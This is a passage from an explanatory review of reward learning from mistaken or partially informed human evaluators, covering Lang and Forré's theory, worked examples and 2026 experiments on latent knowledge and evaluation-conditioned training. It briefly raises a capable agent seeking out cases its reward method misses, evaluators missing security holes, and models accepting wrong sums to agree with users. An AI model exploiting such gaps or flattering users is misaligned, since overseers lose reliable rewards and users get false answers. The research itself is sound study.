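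G_O(o) = ε(o) · R.

Suppose the designer knows λ, ε and all the ratings, but not R. Adding a list R′ to R leaves the ratings unchanged if ε(o) · R′ = 0 for every observation o. The designer can therefore determine G only up to an added function λ(ξ) · R′, where R′ is any such list that they can't rule out in advance. This ambiguity disappears if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o).

In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

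| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only rewards that fit are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are enough to value any story with these features.

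In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The evaluator never believes a hole is present, so the ratings fit any reward for security holes, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece with a hole the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole. The designer can therefore learn the reward from people who make mistakes, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem and the designer knows what they believed.

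### Linear translations

A designer will rarely know exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask when an AI's own features, λ̂ and ε̂, can replace them. Suppose there is a linear map Ψ such that

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o)

for every trajectory and observation. If the designer excludes no rewards on the AI's features, these features can then represent every combination of values and ratings that the person's features can. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity in the AI's features, any reward on them that reproduces the ratings gives every trajectory its correct value.

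The designer fits a list R̂ so that ε̂(o) · R̂ matches the ratings, and then values each trajectory at λ̂(ξ) · R̂. The designer doesn't have to find Ψ, because its existence only ensures that a suitable R̂ exists, namely ΨᵀR.

In a made-up example, a person gives a reward of 1 for each hour that a room is warm. The AI counts hours warmed by the heater and hours warmed by the sun separately, and Ψ adds the two. If the person rates only rooms that the heater has warmed, the ratings fix the AI's reward for the heater's warmth at 1 but leave its reward for the sun's warmth undetermined until the person also rates a room warmed by the sun. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity in the AI's features is never smaller than in the person's, so a finer model may need more varied feedback.

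The equation for ε is harder to satisfy than the one for λ, because the AI has to represent the person's mistakes as well as the facts. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the model. Researchers could also start with tasks in which the video hides the same facts from the AI and the person. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Their work is entirely theoretical and assumes exact translations and values that are linear in the features.

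Symmetries can reduce the feedback that a designer needs. In one example, a hand and a button each occupy one cell of a 2 × 2 grid. The hand moves or presses in each of three steps, and the true value is the number of times it presses the button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so they can't tell the upper cells from the lower ones, but they can see presses. Suppose the designer knows that only presses can earn a reward. Each of the 16 arrangements of the hand and button could still have its own reward for a press. Adding 1 to the reward in an arrangement where the hand is next to the button, and subtracting 1 in its upside-down mirror image, changes no ratings, so the feedback can't determine the reward.

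If the designer also knows that the person doesn't care how the grid is turned or reflected, only three rewards remain to be learned: for pressing when the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. One observation is compatible only with diagonal presses, so it determines the diagonal reward. A second observation then determines the reward for pressing next to the button, and a third the reward for pressing on it.

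Symmetry had the opposite effect in de Blanc's procedure, where it left the agent unable to choose between heads and tails. The difference is that Lang and Forré assume the goal itself has the symmetry. That assumption is reasonable for the button, but for the coin it would rule out any preference for heads, and for the surgical robot it would mean treating a mirrored dog as a healthy one.

### Experiments with language models

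Experiments give some support to the idea that a model's internal state contains answers that its output doesn't. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" language models, in which linear probes (weighted sums of a network's internal activity) recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. This is encouraging for Lang and Forré's approach, which requires the translation to be linear.

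*MechELK* (2026) looks for such knowledge by locating the internal features that seem to carry it, intervening on them to test whether they do, and then altering the model's activity to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. An agent that relied on such a method for its reward would still lack an answer in about one in five of those cases, and a capable agent might seek them out.

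*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn from flawed feedback if its prompts describe the flaw. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. This resembles Lang and Forré's proposal, but uses a description in words instead of the function ε.

In one experiment, they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on political articles with a progressive or conservative slant. Each prompt named the slant, and the test prompts asked for an unbiased article. In the other, a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the evaluator was swayed. The prompts stated this suggestibility, and the test prompts set it to zero.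 The results were:

| Training | Even-handed pairs of articles | Wrong sums accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 47.4% |
| Without descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% |
| With shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% |
| With correct descriptions | 64.8% | 21.6% |

The shuffled descriptions show that the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. But the correct descriptions recovered less than half of the even-handedness that the biased training had removed. The model that graded the articles came from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples, which may have affected the scores. In the addition task, three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree with the user. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small demonstrations.

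None of these experiments replaces a model's representation after the model has learned a reward. The earlier cart-and-pole experiments, which replaced sensor readings with images, come closer to doing so. A more direct test would train a reward on one model's features, transfer it to a model with different features, and check it on cases the original evaluators would have misjudged.
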